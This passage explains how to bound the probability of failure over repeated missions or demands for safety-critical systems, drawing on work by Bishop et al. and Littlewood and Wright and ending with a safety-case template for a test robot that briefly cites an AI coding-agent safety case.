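Given the true model, a robot's missions fail independently. Doubt about the model is different, because if the model is wrong, it is wrong for every mission. Suppose the posterior doubt in the bound f(M) ≤ b is δ, and the robot will fly N missions. If the bound is true, the chance of at least one failure is at most 1 − (1 − b)ᴺ. If it is false, the chance is at most 1. Together,

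Pr(at least one failure in N missions) ≤ δ + 1 − (1 − b)ᴺ.

The doubt δ is counted only once, no matter how many missions there are. With b = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the bound on failure over 100 missions is 0.105. This bound requires δ to be a posterior doubt. If δ is instead the error rate of a certificate, the corresponding bound for deployed systems replaces δ with δ/Pr(deployed).

Bishop and colleagues warn against computing the single-run figure x + y − xy first and then treating the missions as independent. In this example the single-run figure is 0.011, and the shortcut gives a 67% chance of at least one failure in 100 missions, which overstates the risk by a wide margin. However, the shortcut understates the risk of large losses, which matters to an insurer who covers a fleet with shared software. If the model is wrong, all 100 missions may fail. The stated doubt allows this a probability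 of up to 1%, but the shortcut puts it near zero.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, use the same reasoning to decide how fast a fleet may grow. They start from a prior probability that the system has no dangerous faults, and calculate how much further operation an accident-free record supports. An operator with 92% prior confidence who wants a 95% chance of no accident can plan for five times the operation completed so far. For a fleet of constant size, one year without an accident therefore supports five more years. If new vehicles join at a steady rate from the start, the fleet completes five times its first year's operation in only about 1.45 more years, because it keeps growing. One accident removes this confidence completely, since the argument depends on the system having no dangerous faults.

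### Two requirements that need different tests

A regulator can ask for a high posterior probability that the failure probability is below a limit, or for a low chance of failure over a stated period. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, compare the two for a reactor protection system, using a uniform prior. Their posterior-bound requirement is 99% probability that the system's probability of failure per demand is below 1 in 1,000, and their predictive requirement is 99% probability that the next 46 demands bring no failure. They chose 46 so that 4,602 failure-free demands satisfy both.

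| Failures during testing | Demands for the posterior bound | Demands for the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 9 | 18,778 | 46,239 |

The chance of a failure in the next 46 demands is roughly 46 times the posterior mean, which is (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r failures in n demands. The first failure doubles the mean, so the total number of demands has to double to bring the mean back to its earlier value. The same failure raises the 99% limit by only about 44%.

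The choice of requirement matters most when a failure comes late. If the system fails on demand 4,602 and engineers repair it, the posterior-bound rule requires only 2,033 more failure-free demands, fewer than the original test did. The predictive rule requires 4,627. Littlewood and Wright prefer the predictive rule for safety-critical systems, partly because it always requires a longer test after a failed one. Neither rule accounts for whether the repair made the system better or worse.

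They also call it "dangerously misleading" to treat a 99% bound of 0.001 as the true failure probability, because the remaining 1% of the probability could lie anywhere between 0.001 and 1. How much this matters depends on what the assessor accepts about that 1%. Under the full uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure give a chance of failure on the next demand of about 0.0002. If the assessor accepts only the 99% statement, that chance could be as high as 0.011, about 50 times higher.

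### A template for one claim

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked safety case for a company's coding agent. Its main claim is that the agent, including any updates, has a less than 1 in 10,000 probability of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. The safety case then lists the evidence, the assumptions behind each step and the findings that would defeat the claim. A deployer also needs a numerical probability that the claim is wrong, since a 5% chance that it is wrong would raise the worst-case probability of harm from 0.01% to about 5%.

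The template below includes that number. The example is a robot that has completed 4,602 test missions without a failure.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| System and period | Policy version 3, next 40 missions |
| Failure | The robot leaves the track |
| Bound per mission | b = 0.001 |
| Error rate and its type | 1% posterior doubt that the bound holds |
| Prior | Uniform on the failure probability |
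| Selection | One policy tested, none discarded |
| Model assumptions | Missions independent given the model; same failure probability in tests and in use; every failure recorded |
| Doubt about the assumptions | 2%, judged after the tests |
| Deployment conditions | Same floor, load and speed as in the tests |
| Chance of any failure | At most 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.039 = 0.069 |
| Withdrawal | After any failure, software update or change of floor |

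For a frequentist certificate, the engineer leaves the prior blank, enters δ as an error rate over repeated data sets, and reports how many candidates were tested and how many passed. The deployer can use these two counts to estimate δ/Pr(deployed). If the certificate covers a distribution of environments, the engineer also needs to state where the sampled environments came from and what share of new ones may fall short of the stated level.

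The entries also help the engineer decide what to improve. If the regulator accepts the whole uniform prior, the chance of a failure in the next 40 missions falls from 4.9% to 0.9%, before adding the 2% for doubt about the assumptions. That 2% is then the largest term, and repeating the same test won't reduce it, so the engineer would do better to check that the test floor matches the real one and that the log records every failure.
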